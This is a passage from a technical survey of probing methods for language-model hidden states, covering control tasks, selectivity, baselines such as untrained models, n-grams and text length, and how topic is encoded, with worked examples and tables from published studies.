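The random labels are unrelated to grammar, so the probe has to memorise them word by word. It can still do well on the test sentences, because most of their words also occur in the training sentences. If a share $s$ of the test words occurs in training, the probe can be expected to reach an accuracy of at most $s$ plus chance accuracy on the remaining $1-s$.

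Hewitt and Liang obtained these results on the first of the two layers above the word vectors in ELMo:

| Probe | Part-of-speech accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| MLP, one hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP, much smaller hidden layer | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are nearly tied on the real task. But the large MLP could learn arbitrary labels almost as well as real ones, so its 97.3% is weak evidence that parts of speech are easily accessible in ELMo's representations. This low selectivity shows that the MLP could have memorised words on the real task, not that it did. Dropout, which randomly switches off inputs during training and was then the most popular way to restrain a probe, left the MLP's selectivity at 4.1. A smaller hidden layer, fewer training sentences or a well-chosen L2 penalty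 worked better. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang suggest comparing them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their material.

Selectivity values can be compared only if they use the same control task. In a second experiment, the probes had to find the word on which each word grammatically depends. The MLP scored 92.3% on the real labels and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7. The control randomly assigned each word one of only three rules, such as "attach to the first word", so it was easy to memorise, and the negative selectivity doesn't mean that ELMo doesn't encode syntax.

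The control task can also change the ranking of layers. These are the results of the linear probe on both layers, and on a version of ELMo whose upper part never received any training:

| Hidden states | Accuracy (%) | Control accuracy (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, untrained above the word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

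Probes on layer 1 are slightly more accurate than probes on layer 2, which barely outperform probes on an untrained network, but layer 2 clearly has the highest selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, so a probe there can rely on it more. They leave open which layer represents parts of speech better.

### Why random labels fail for whole documents

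The survey by Barez and colleagues describes a control task as one that assigns random labels to inputs, and recommends that every probing study report one. This description works for words, because the same words appear again in the test set. Documents rarely reappear, so if each document gets its own random label, a probe learns nothing in training that it can use on the test set.

Suppose there are $K$ topics and we draw each document's control label uniformly. The probe's prediction $\hat{y}$ for a test document depends on the training data and on that document, and the label $y$ is independent of both. Therefore

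$$P(\hat{y} = y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} P(\hat{y} = k) \cdot \frac{1}{K} = \frac{1}{K}$$

If each document gets a random control label from 20 topics, every probe has a control accuracy of 5% on new documents, whether it is an MLP that memorised all of its training documents or a probe that learned nothing. Selectivity is then accuracy minus a constant, so it ranks probes exactly as accuracy does.

Several papers use shuffled-label controls to report selectivity or draw conclusions about the probe. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) tested whether an MLP probe could tell from the representations of two country names whether the countries share a border. Accuracy on the shuffled labels was between 0.49 and 0.52 for all six models, so the selectivities of 0.30 to 0.37 are just accuracy above guessing. *Refit the Probe* (2026) shuffled labels across whole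 sequences, and on one of its tasks control accuracy stayed between 0.498 and 0.502 at every layer. Subtracting a control this flat lowers the layer curve without changing its shape.

*Knowing Before Answering* (2026) trained three-class probes on 13 models. When the labels were shuffled, accuracy fell from 0.69–0.91 to about 0.33 in every model. The paper interprets this as a sign that the classifier does not simply separate arbitrary classes. But no classifier could predict new random labels, however well it memorised, so the result cannot show how much these probes memorise.

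*Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) uses both designs. For its classification tasks, it gives each word a fixed random label and notes that the control probe can score high on the test set by memorising words. For its tasks on short word sequences, it draws the random targets separately for the training and test sets, which prevents the control probe from generalising.

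### Controls based on shared sources

A useful control for documents assigns random labels by a property that training and test texts share. For topic and quality, the natural choice is the website, with all documents from the same website getting one randomly chosen label. A probe can then succeed on new documents only if it can recognise their website from the hidden states and has memorised that website's label.

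This control measures a probe's capacity to memorise websites, so each website must have documents in both the training set and the test set. A grouped split, which keeps all of a website's documents in one set, would return control accuracy to chance. It would also stop the real probe from using memorised websites, so the test would measure the probe's accuracy without that shortcut. This makes the grouped split the stronger safeguard when there are enough websites to allow it.

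A control task for authorship has to assign random labels to something else that an author's articles have in common, such as the newspaper section, rather than to the authors themselves. With 13 authors and 13 labels, labelling authors at random mostly renames the classes, so the probe would do about as well as on the real task. If the probe can learn random labels for sections, it could also be identifying authors by what they write about.

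Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) used two controls of this kind together in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They saved the hidden states of two models as the models reasoned step by step. They then inserted each state into a second run in which the model had to answer immediately, and labelled the state by whether that answer was correct. A linear probe predicted the label from the state. States from early in the reasoning led to correct answers more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

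Their first control gives all the states at a position one fixed random label, which a probe can predict only by recovering the position. The second takes the real labels and shuffles them among the states at the same position, separately in each part of the data. Every position keeps its true success rate, but which question's state succeeds becomes random. The figures are mean AUCs over 25 tasks:

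| Model | Real labels | Random label per position | Real labels shuffled within position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.552 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.532 |

A linear probe can thus exploit position to some degree, but it can gain little from the real success rates of the positions. Selectivity against the second control was positive for all 50 probes. It fell to 0.042 for Qwen on a task about causal judgement, where the probe was close to chance. When Mehrafarin and Konstas applied probes to tasks the probes had not been trained on, they dropped the first control because the random labels of one task have no relation to those of another. Per-document labels are useless for the same reason.

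The second control shuffles the true topic labels among the documents of each website. A cooking site with one travel article still has one travel label, but it is now probably attached to a recipe. A probe can still learn that the site's documents are mostly about cooking, by recognising either the site or the subject. Selectivity against this control therefore measures only how well the probe tells apart documents on different topics from the same website. If every website has a single topic, shuffling changes nothing and selectivity is zero however good the probe is, because the data cannot separate topic from website.

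### An example with 20 topics

A hypothetical collection has 24,000 documents on 20 topics, eight from each of 3,000 websites. Six documents from each website go into the training set and two into the test set. We fit a linear probe and an MLP probe at one layer, first on the real topics, then on one random label per website, then on one random label per document.

| Probe | Topic accuracy (%) | Control by website (%) | Selectivity | Control by document (%) | Topic accuracy minus control by document |
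|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 84 | 31 | 53 | 5 | 79 |
| MLP | 86 | 79 | 7 | 5 | 81 |

The MLP is slightly the better probe according to the last column, but the website control shows that it also memorises websites very well.

We can estimate how much of each probe's topic accuracy memorisation could account for. Assume that a probe on the website control either recalls the label of a website, with probability $r$, or guesses among the 20 labels. Control accuracy is then $r + (1-r)/20$, which gives $r = 0.27$ for the linear probe and $r = 0.78$ for the MLP. Assume also that 90% of documents are on their website's usual topic. A probe that did nothing except recall the usual topics of websites, and guess otherwise, would have an accuracy of

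$$0.27 \times 0.9 + 0.73 \times 0.05 \approx 28\% \quad\text{(linear)}$$

$$0.78 \times 0.9 + 0.22 \times 0.05 \approx 71\% \quad\text{(MLP)}$$

The linear probe's 84% is far higher than it could score by memorising websites. The MLP could score most of its 86% that way, though it may have learned the topics instead. A grouped split, which tests the MLP on websites absent from its training data, would settle this. If the MLP still scores near 86%, it did not need to memorise websites.

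Selectivity in this design depends heavily on the number of websites. A linear probe on vectors with 2,048 coordinates can fit any labelling of up to about 2,000 well-separated groups. With 50 websites, both probes would probably learn the random labels almost perfectly, so both selectivities would be low.

### The objection from prompt-based probes

Control tasks rest on the assumption that accuracy on random labels is due to the probe alone, because the representation does not contain those labels. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, tested this assumption after it gave them a contradictory result. Instead of a separate classifier, they trained a series of vectors, placed in front of the text, that make the frozen GPT-2 model output the label itself. They compared this prompt probe with two ordinary probes on GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights.

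| Probe | Part of speech, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control, trained GPT-2 (%) | Part of speech, random GPT-2 (%) | Control, random GPT-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 94.28 | 74.48 | 13.14 | 7.66 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 69.58 | 47.89 | 45.71 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 48.75 | 38.84 | 35.76 |

The prompt probe has the worst selectivity of the three probes on the trained model, at 19.80 against 24.43 and 40.81. On the random model, however, it barely beats the 12.58% accuracy of always predicting the most common part of speech, while the other two probes learn a good deal. By this test, the prompt probe learns the least on its own.

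All three probes do much worse on the control task when the model is random. Li and colleagues conclude that control accuracy depends on the representation as well as on the probe, and this seems right. No representation contains the random labels, so the probe has to memorise them, which it can do only if it can tell the words apart. Some hidden states make this easier than others. The ELMo results above also show this, since the same linear probe scored 75.7%, 71.2% and 65.2% on the control task with three sets of hidden states.

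Despite this objection, control tasks can still be used for one purpose, comparing classifiers that receive the same hidden states. Any difference in control accuracy then comes from the classifiers. This doesn't apply to the prompt probe, because its added vectors change the hidden states and involve all of GPT-2 in memorising the control labels.

Selectivity can be misleading when comparing layers. From ELMo's first layer to its second, part-of-speech accuracy fell by 0.6 points and control accuracy by 6.0, so selectivity rose only because words became harder to recognise. A topic probe's selectivity could likewise rise with depth while its accuracy stayed flat, because websites had become harder to identify. Plotting real and control accuracy as separate curves avoids this confusion.

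### What each baseline rules out

Control tasks deal with what a probe can learn for itself. Five other comparisons deal with simpler sources of accuracy.

| Baseline | What the classifier receives | Explanation it rules out if the probe does clearly better |
|---|---|---|
| Label permutation | Hidden states, with labels shuffled across documents | Chance, unequal class sizes, a faulty procedure |
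| Untrained model | Hidden states from the same architecture with random weights | Any network of this shape would do |
| Word n-grams | Counts of words and short word sequences | The vocabulary gives the label away |
| Input embeddings | The mean of the token vectors before the first layer | Word meanings suffice, without context |
| Text length | The number of tokens | Long and short documents have different labels |

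#### Label permutation

Shuffled labels are a poor control task but a sound test of significance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the general formula. If $T$ is the probe's score and $T_1, \dots, T_B$ are the scores of $B$ repetitions under a null model (here, with shuffled labels), then

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : T_b \ge T\}}{B + 1}$$

With 20 shuffled runs, the smallest possible $p$ is 0.048, and with 100 it is 0.0099. Each run should include every choice made in the real analysis. If a researcher picks the best of 32 layers by test score, they must do the same in each shuffled run, and the shuffled scores will then be somewhat above chance.

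*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) shuffles only the training labels. The stated purpose is to check that performance depends on the match between labels and hidden states, not on label balance or the fitting procedure, and the control serves that limited purpose. A probe that passes may still get all its accuracy from websites, vocabulary or length, because shuffling breaks the labels' link to those features as well as to the property being probed.

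#### Untrained models

Probes on untrained networks can be surprisingly accurate. The dead salmon paper is named after a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans appeared to show a dead fish responding to the emotions in photographs of people. The paper fitted probes to BERT and to 100 copies with random weights. On the sentiment of 1,000 sentences from film reviews, the probes on the trained BERT were much more accurate than guessing at every layer, but they were not significantly better than the probes on the random copies at any layer. The gap widened in the later layers, so a larger sample might show a difference. On parts of speech, only the probes on the middle layers were significantly better than those on the random copies.

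Much of the information about parts of speech is already in the token vectors and remains after they pass through layers with random weights, so the paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. The comparison measures only what training added to the layers.

*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) found similar results when it ran its search for interpretable features on untrained copies of three models. The untrained copies scored 0.60 to 0.68, compared with 0.76 to 0.84 for the trained models and 0.5 for chance. In one untrained copy, 11 of 175 features passed the paper's threshold for being discoverable. The paper attributes these scores to similarities between the input vectors, which random layers preserve.

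For documents there is a simple reason to expect high scores from untrained models. Let $f_v$ be the share of a document's tokens that are token $v$ in the vocabulary, and let $e_v$ be that token's initial vector. The mean of the initial vectors is $\sum_v f_v e_v$, and a linear probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w \cdot \sum_v f_v e_v = \sum_v f_v \,(w \cdot e_v)$$

A linear probe with weights $w$ on the average of a document's token embeddings is a word-frequency classifier in which token $v$ has the weight $w \cdot e_v$. It works even if the embeddings are random, because random vectors with thousands of coordinates are nearly perpendicular and the frequencies remain easy to tell apart. Random attention layers mostly add further averages of the same vectors. A topic probe on an untrained model should therefore do far better than the 5% expected from guessing among 20 topics, so guessing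 is too weak a baseline for a probe on the trained model.

An untrained baseline can keep the model's trained word vectors, which isolates the contribution of the layers, or reset every weight, which also removes what the model learned about individual words. The choice affects the result. Hewitt and Liang kept ELMo's trained word vectors, and control accuracy was higher than in the trained layers. Li and colleagues reset every weight in GPT-2, and control accuracy fell.

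#### Word n-grams

An n-gram is a sequence of $n$ words or characters. The usual baseline counts n-grams of one and two words, reduces the weight of those that occur in many documents (a scheme called TF-IDF), and fits a logistic regression to the weighted counts. It needs no language model, and it often performs nearly as well as the probe.

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, probed Llama-3.2-3B for the emotion in short descriptions of personal experiences, using 400 descriptions for each of ten emotions. The best layer reached 63.6%, compared with 54.6% for TF-IDF and 10% for guessing, so word counts alone gave 83% of the probe's gain over guessing. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six levels of cognitive difficulty, from recall upwards. Its probes reached 90%, compared with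 73% for TF-IDF and 16.7% for guessing. A classifier on sentence embeddings (vectors from a separate model trained to represent sentences) reached 62%, less than TF-IDF, so a more sophisticated text baseline is not always stronger.

The size of the gap depends on the property. Lee and Kondor found that TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.90 to 0.98 for detecting toxic text and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, which can be recognised by slurs and stock phrases. For sentiment, TF-IDF had an AUC of 0.83 and their probe had 0.97, a difference they attribute to phrases such as "not bad". Topic is presumably closer to the first two tasks. The gap also depends on the number of labelled documents. Their TF-IDF classifier for toxicity had an AUC of 0.836 with 500 labels and 0.904 with about 5,000, so a fair baseline must be trained on the same documents as the probe. It should also use the same part of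 each document. If the probe reads a hidden state at the 100th token, as in the study by Fan and colleagues, the n-gram classifier should get only the first 100 tokens.

A probe that beats an n-gram baseline by a few points may still rely mainly on vocabulary. One way to check is to test both on texts whose vocabulary suggests the wrong label, such as an astronomy article full of cooking metaphors for a topic probe. *Structured but Silent* (2026) did this for probes that predict which capabilities a user's request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the Llama 3.1 8B probes beat a word-count classifier by 12 to 23 percentage points, depending on the type of capability.

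Word counts are too narrow a baseline for authorship because they miss punctuation and spelling. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* uses sequences of three to five characters, which capture both.

#### Input embeddings

An n-gram classifier learns about words only from the labelled documents. If "telescope" occurs in the training set and "observatory" does not, the classifier cannot connect them. Pretraining often gives such words similar initial token vectors in the language model, so a probe may beat n-grams without using context. Fitting the same probe to the average of a document's initial vectors tests for this. The average is necessary even when the main probe uses the last token, because that token's initial vector contains no information about the rest of the document.

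The dead salmon paper shows how much the initial vectors can contribute. It repeated a well-known experiment in which a linear probe predicts the latitude and longitude of places from a model's hidden states for their names. In Pythia-160m, the initial vectors alone gave an $R^2$ of about 0.45. Randomising only the layers above them lowered $R^2$ to about 0.38 by the last layer. The trained layers did slightly better than the randomised ones in the early layers, and the difference was statistically clear by the last layer. The model's later layers do improve its representation of location, which is already fairly good in the initial vectors.

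Subtracting the embedding score from a layer's score can understate what the layer adds, so the conditional measure from Hewitt and colleagues is the better comparison here.

#### Text length

Length is the simplest baseline and one of the easiest to forget. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (Di Cicco, 2026) probed the last token of 444 programming problems to predict whether the model's code would pass its tests. The probe had an AUC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a baseline that used only the number of tokens in the problem.

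To see whether the probe depended on length, Di Cicco fitted a regression of each coordinate $h_j$ on the token count $n$, using only the training documents, and probed what remained:

$$\tilde{h}_j = h_j - (a_j + c_j n)$$

The AUC fell only to 0.842. Since the regression is linear, the adjusted coordinates may still depend on length nonlinearly. This is probably not serious here, because three non-linear classifiers did no better with the token count than logistic regression did. If harder problems are longer, the adjustment also removes part of the effect of difficulty.

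Both concerns apply to document quality, where length may be a by-product of quality as well as a shortcut for predicting it. Matching documents by length is a cleaner solution when there are enough documents.

#### Combining the baselines

Beating each baseline separately is not enough, since a probe could combine vocabulary with length and outdo both. Garg proposes to decide in advance which simple inputs count as trivial, fit the best available predictor to all of them together, and treat its score as a floor. With a ceiling estimated from the full input, the probe's score becomes a share of the available range:

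$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

A topic probe with an accuracy of 84%, a floor of 78% and a ceiling of 90% covers half the range between floor and ceiling. If the floor were 40%, the same accuracy would cover 88% of the range. Choosing the floor still takes judgement. When there is no obvious choice, Garg suggests reporting several floors, each adding more inputs to the previous one.

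Garg also computed text-only baselines for four well-known probing studies. Together, the studies had claimed that language models internally represent where places are, which statements are true, the state of an Othello game and who the user is. Some of these claims held up, but the text itself largely explained the others.

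## Probing for topic

In recent open-weight models, linear probes for topic do about as well at the last layer as in the middle of the network, while probes for sentiment do clearly better in the middle. In theory, hidden states should encode topic, because knowing the topic helps predict the next word.

### Categories and mixtures

Some studies define a topic as a category from a fixed list. WebOrganizer, a scheme for sorting web pages, has 24 categories, including food, law and travel. A trained classifier assigns them, because nobody can label millions of pages by hand. A probe fitted to these labels therefore learns to reproduce the classifier's output, including its mistakes. If the classifier labels 90% of pages correctly, a probe that identified the true topic every time would score only 90%.

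Other studies use a topic model to find the topics. The best-known one, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), assumes that documents are generated as follows.

1. Each of $K$ topics is a probability distribution $\beta_k$ over the vocabulary.
2. Each document $i$ has a mixture $\theta_i$ of these topics, say 70% topic 4 and 30% topic 9.
3. For every word in the document, draw a topic from $\theta_i$, then draw the word from that topic's distribution.

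Fitting LDA to a collection means inferring the most plausible topic mixtures and word distributions from the words in its documents. Nobody names the topics in advance. In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang, McCoy and colleagues (2023) fitted 20 topics to Wikipedia articles, then named ten of them based on their most characteristic words. "Storm", "hurricane" and "winds" became "Weather". "Years", "family" and "death" became "Biography", which is closer to a kind of article than to a subject.

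A linear probe can predict a mixture with the same softmax formula that it uses for categories. The loss replaces the single correct class with the whole mixture:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \theta_{ik} \log p(k \mid h_i)$$

Accuracy is then the share of documents for which the largest topic in the probe's prediction is also the largest in LDA's mixture.

### Topic, genre, format and domain

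Topic is what a text is about, and genre is what kind of text it is. The two can vary independently:

| Text | Topic | Genre |
|---|---|---|
| A bread recipe | Food | Recipe |
| A judgment in a lawsuit over a copied bread recipe | Law and food | Court judgment |
| A judgment about a parking fine | Law and transport | Court judgment |
| A forum thread about a loaf that did not rise | Food | Discussion |

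A document about a lawsuit over a recipe has no single correct topic label. A classifier has to pick either law or food, whereas a mixture of topics can include both.

Format is the equivalent of genre for web pages, such as tutorial, product page or forum thread. WebOrganizer lists formats separately from topics. "Domain" is the most confusing of these terms because it can mean a subject area, a website's address or one component of a training corpus, such as Wikipedia or computer code.

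Topic and genre are correlated on the web, so a probe trained to detect topic may detect genre instead. If nearly all the food pages in a training set are recipes, a probe can label them correctly by detecting quantities and imperative verbs. It would label a knitting pattern as food and miss a lawsuit about food. Held-out accuracy would not reveal this, because the test set has the same correlation. A researcher can sample the data so that every topic has the same mix of genres, or report accuracy separately on pages whose genre is unusual for their topic.

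### Results on recent models

Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues (2026) report the largest recent set of results in *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module*. They fitted linear probes throughout nine language models from the Qwen3, Llama3 and Gemma3 families, with 1 to 12 billion parameters. They represented each document by its mean activation over all text tokens and took the labels from 24 classification tasks in 31 languages.

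Ten of these tasks seem to sort texts by subject, though the paper does not group tasks by the property they test. Eight of the ten use news articles, one uses tweets, and one (DBpedia) uses encyclopaedia entries, sorted by the kind of thing they describe. On these ten tasks, moving the probe from the last layer to 60% of the model's depth changed accuracy by between −4.7 and +0.6 percentage points, averaged over the nine models. On the eight sentiment tasks, the same move raised accuracy by 2.0 to 8.9 points.

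The averages conceal large differences between model families. These figures are accuracies in percent, averaged over the three models in each family:

| Task | Family | Last layer | 60% depth | 60% depth, normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DBpedia | Qwen3 | 91.2 | 84.8 | 89.1 |
| DBpedia | Llama3 | 90.9 | 92.7 | 93.4 |
| DBpedia | Gemma3 | 91.9 | 90.0 | 92.9 |
| Tweet topics | Qwen3 | 66.2 | 56.7 | 59.8 |
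| Tweet topics | Llama3 | 66.2 | 65.7 | 67.6 |
| Tweet topics | Gemma3 | 68.2 | 64.0 | 66.7 |

In Qwen3, topic is much harder to probe at 60% depth than at the end of the network. In Llama3, the pattern is reversed on DBpedia, so layer-wise topic results from one model family are a poor guide to another.

The last column uses a different vector from the same layer, the one the MLP receives after a normalisation step rescales each token's vector to a standard size. Probes on these rescaled vectors at 60% depth beat probes on the last layer's ordinary hidden states in eight of the ten topic tasks. The comparison slightly favours the 60% probes, because Odonnat and colleagues chose that depth as the average best depth on the same benchmark.

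Rescaling a vector adds no information about topic, so the improvement must come mostly from making topic easier to extract. This is plausibly because a few tokens have very long vectors, which dominate an ordinary mean but not a mean of rescaled vectors. If so, part of the apparent drop in topic accuracy at 60% depth comes from how the researcher built the document vector. The normalised vector also lacks the output of that layer's own MLP, so rescaling may not be the whole explanation.

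In *Layer by Layer* (2025), at least one intermediate layer beat the last layer on nearly every task in MTEB, a collection of tests for text representations, with average gains of 2% to 16%. This is compatible with the topic results above because the paper compares the best of many intermediate layers with the last, while Odonnat and colleagues' comparison here uses one fixed depth. Picking the best score also inflates it, though chance alone is unlikely to produce gains of 16%.

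*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests another reason why probing at a fixed depth could do badly. On MTEB's classification tasks, accuracy rose from the early to the middle layers, fell, and recovered near the top of the network. A probe at 60% depth could easily land in that dip. Clustering, which groups texts without training on labels, showed no dip and generally improved with depth. MTEB's clustering tasks mostly group texts by subject, so the clustering result may be more relevant to topic.

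Diffusion language models generate text by filling in all positions over many steps instead of word by word, so researchers can also ask at which step topic appears. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026), in *Steering Without Breaking*, found features inside four such models that distinguish sports news from business news, and tracked them during generation. In MDLM, a model with 124 million parameters, the topic features completed half of their growth in the first 2% of the steps, while the sentiment features needed 23%. The timing varies between models, and in DREAM, which has 7 billion parameters, all the features emerged in the final quarter. These results do not show which layers encode topic best. The distance between the two classes on each feature, measured in standard deviations like $d'$, was two to three times as large for topic as for sentiment. However, sports and business are easy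 to tell apart, and results could differ for 20 topics with fuzzy borders.

*Exploring How LLMs Capture and Represent Domain-Specific Knowledge* (2025) found that hidden states form separate groups for queries from different subject areas, and that the spread of these states increases in deeper layers. Fine-tuning left the separation largely unchanged. The growing spread is weak evidence that subjects become easier to tell apart, because every layer adds to the residual stream and its vectors tend to get longer with depth. Distances within a subject can therefore grow as fast as those between subjects.

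All of these studies assign one label to a whole text, but the topic of a long document can change. In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) studied such changes for four abstract concepts, including ambition and envy. They generated stories of 32 sentences in which the concept appears only in the two sentences that connect the paragraphs, and applied a probe to the newest token after every word. In an example from layer 13 of Llama-3-8B, the probe's output rose when a sentence implied ambition and fell when the story moved on.

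If topic behaves the same way, a probe on the last token would mostly predict the topic of a document's closing passage. An article about astronomy that ends with an invitation to a bake sale could be classified as cooking. A probe on the mean over tokens should be less sensitive to the ending.

### Why next-word prediction favours topic

Zhang and colleagues explain why a model that learns only to predict the next word should encode topic. Their argument starts from sequences whose order does not matter. A sequence is exchangeable if reordering its words leaves its probability unchanged. For such sequences, a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti implies that the best prediction of the next word has the form

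$$p(x_{n+1} \mid x_{1:n}) = \int p(x_{n+1} \mid \theta)\, p(\theta \mid x_{1:n})\, d\theta$$

where $x_{1:n}$ are the words so far and $\theta$ is the hidden source that generated them. If LDA generated the document, $\theta$ is its topic mixture. The formula has two steps: infer from the words so far how probable each mixture is, then average the predictions that the mixtures make.

For example, suppose that a document is entirely about cooking or entirely about astronomy, with equal probability, and that the language has three words. "The" has a probability of 0.75 in both topics. "Oven" has a probability of 0.20 in cooking and 0.05 in astronomy, and "orbit" has the reverse. After the words "the oven", the probability that the topic is cooking is

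$$q = \frac{0.75 \times 0.20}{0.75 \times 0.20 + 0.75 \times 0.05} = 0.8$$

The word "the" cancels out, and "oven the" would give the same result. The probability that the next word is "oven" is $0.8 \times 0.20 + 0.2 \times 0.05 = 0.17$. In general it is $0.05 + 0.15q$, so we can calculate $q$ from the model's prediction if that prediction is correct. The model's final hidden state determines its prediction, so it must also determine the probability of each topic, even if nobody trained the model on topic labels.

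Real text is not exchangeable, since "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" differ in meaning. Zhang and colleagues argue that the theorem still applies approximately to properties that depend little on word order. Topic is the clearest example, and they also suggest authorship and sentiment.

The argument has limits even for exchangeable text. It covers only differences between topics that affect the next word, so the model would not need to distinguish two topics with the same word distribution. It also applies only to the state from which the model makes its prediction, not to earlier layers, so it fits the good last-layer results described above but does not predict how the middle layers should compare. Finally, even if the final state determines the topic, a linear probe may not be able to recover it, so this has to be tested by experiment.

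### The experiments in *Deep de Finetti*

Zhang and colleagues first tested the argument on artificial text that was fully exchangeable. They used LDA to generate 10,000 documents of 100 words each from five topics, and trained a small causal transformer to predict the next word. A linear probe on its hidden states identified a document's main topic 82.8% of the time. LDA, whose assumptions hold exactly for this data, reached 87%. When the documents had more evenly mixed topics, the probe's accuracy fell to 70.5% and LDA's to 79.6%.

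A simpler system, which learned one vector per word together with the probe, beat the transformer with 85.8% on the easier documents. This raised a doubt about the results, because a probe might need only information about which words occurred and learn the topics by itself. To check this, Zhang and colleagues generated five collections, each from a different set of topics, and trained one transformer on each. They then fitted probes for all five collections to every transformer. The probes did well only on the collection their transformer was trained on. If the transformers had merely given each word a distinct vector, the probes should have done about equally well on all five.

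For natural text they used 20 Newsgroups, about 18,000 posts from online discussion groups, and WikiText-103, a set of high-quality Wikipedia articles. The labels were mixtures from LDA, with 20 or 100 topics, and not the names of the newsgroups. The probe received the mean over all tokens in the last layer. These are some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | Newsgroups, 20 topics | Newsgroups, 100 topics | WikiText, 20 topics | WikiText, 100 topics |
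|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat (7 billion parameters) | 62.9 | 43.2 | 85.3 | 69.9 |
| GPT-2 Large | 62.4 | 43.1 | 88.5 | 74.2 |
| GPT-2 | 61.4 | 42.3 | 86.7 | 73.9 |
| BERT | 56.3 | 38.6 | 84.9 | 72.4 |
| GPT-2 with random weights | 27.3 | 13.8 | 58.1 | 32.9 |

The random GPT-2 does far better than guessing (5% and 1%) because a mean of token vectors preserves word frequencies. On WikiText with 20 topics, it reaches 58.1%, so training accounts for only 28.6 of GPT-2's 86.7 points. On the newsgroups, training accounts for 34.1 of its 61.4 points.

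The theory also predicts that BERT, which learns to fill in missing words instead of predicting the next word, should encode topic less well. The newsgroup results support this. On 7,532 test documents, BERT scored five to seven points below the causal models with 20 topics and about four to five points below them with 100. The WikiText results provide little evidence either way because the test set has only 60 articles. Each article accounts for 1.7 points, so GPT-2's lead over BERT with 20 topics is about one article.

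A more serious problem is that the topic labels come from LDA, which estimates its mixtures from word counts alone. A classifier trained on word counts would therefore have access to everything that determines the label, but the paper reports no such classifier for the natural texts. Its results show that training makes the information in word counts much easier for a linear probe to use. They do not show that the model represents anything about topic beyond vocabulary. Labels based on human judgements of what a text is about would be harder to predict.

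Zhang and colleagues also tried other layers and report that early and late layers encode topic mixtures about equally well, but they give no layer-by-layer results. This similarity is unsurprising because their labels depend only on word counts, and the initial token vectors already contain most of what the probe needs. It does not contradict the differences between layers that Odonnat and colleagues found, since the labels in that study did not come from a topic model.

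Zhang and colleagues also tested whether GPT-2 predicted words better where the probe had the right topic, using 701,243 positions in the newsgroup posts. After adjustment for the document and the position in it, GPT-2's prediction error was 0.15 lower where the probe was right. By comparison, the error fell by 0.78 from the beginning of a document to its end. The association is in the expected direction but small, and it does not show that GPT-2 uses the topic to make its predictions.

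### Topic in recurrent networks

Before transformers, many language models were LSTMs, recurrent networks that process a text word by word and update a single running state. Several research groups tried to improve them by adding a topic model, because they thought LSTMs handled grammar well but did not retain a document's subject. In *Revisiting Topic-Guided Language Models*, Zheng, Vafa and Blei (2023) retested four of these combinations and found that none predicted words better than a plain LSTM of similar size with access to all the preceding text. Earlier comparisons had often given the plain LSTM only the current sentence.

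Zheng and colleagues used a probe to find out why the topic models did not help. They fitted a linear regression to predict topic proportions from the plain LSTM's state at the start of every 30-word chunk. TDLM, the best of the four combinations, had estimated these proportions from the text up to that point. They repeated this using an LSTM with random weights.

| Collection | $R^2$, trained | $R^2$, random | Main topic correct, trained (%) | Main topic correct, random (%) |
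|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP news | 0.621 | 0.134 | 34.0 | 3.6 |
| IMDB film reviews | 0.400 | 0.023 | 18.0 | 2.8 |
| British National Corpus | 0.379 | 0.073 | 31.4 | 9.8 |
| WikiText-2 | 0.352 | 0.018 | 51.0 | 12.8 |

On news, the LSTM's state explained 62% of the variance in topic proportions, the only figure that summaries of this study usually give. On the other collections, it explained between 35% and 40%. The random LSTM did much worse than the random GPT-2, probably because the GPT-2 probe received an average over the whole document, while a random LSTM soon loses information about earlier words. Beating the random LSTM is therefore less impressive than beating an average of word vectors would be, but the study did not test that baseline.

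The regression did worse on topics from another combined model, TopicRNN, with $R^2$ between 0.067 and 0.232. TopicRNN's topics were largely incoherent lists of words by the paper's automatic measure. An LSTM is unlikely to encode an incoherent topic, so the low scores may be due more to the labels than to the network.

Topic takes longer to learn than grammar. Saphra and Lopez (2019) compared an LSTM's hidden states throughout training with those of networks trained to label parts of speech or topics. The similarity to the part-of-speech network developed earlier than the similarity to the topic network.

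### Topic as a hidden aid to other probes

Because topic is easy to decode, it can raise the score of a probe for another property. Any property that is more common in some topics than in others is partly predictable from topic alone. This applies to authorship, since many authors write mainly about one subject, and to document quality.

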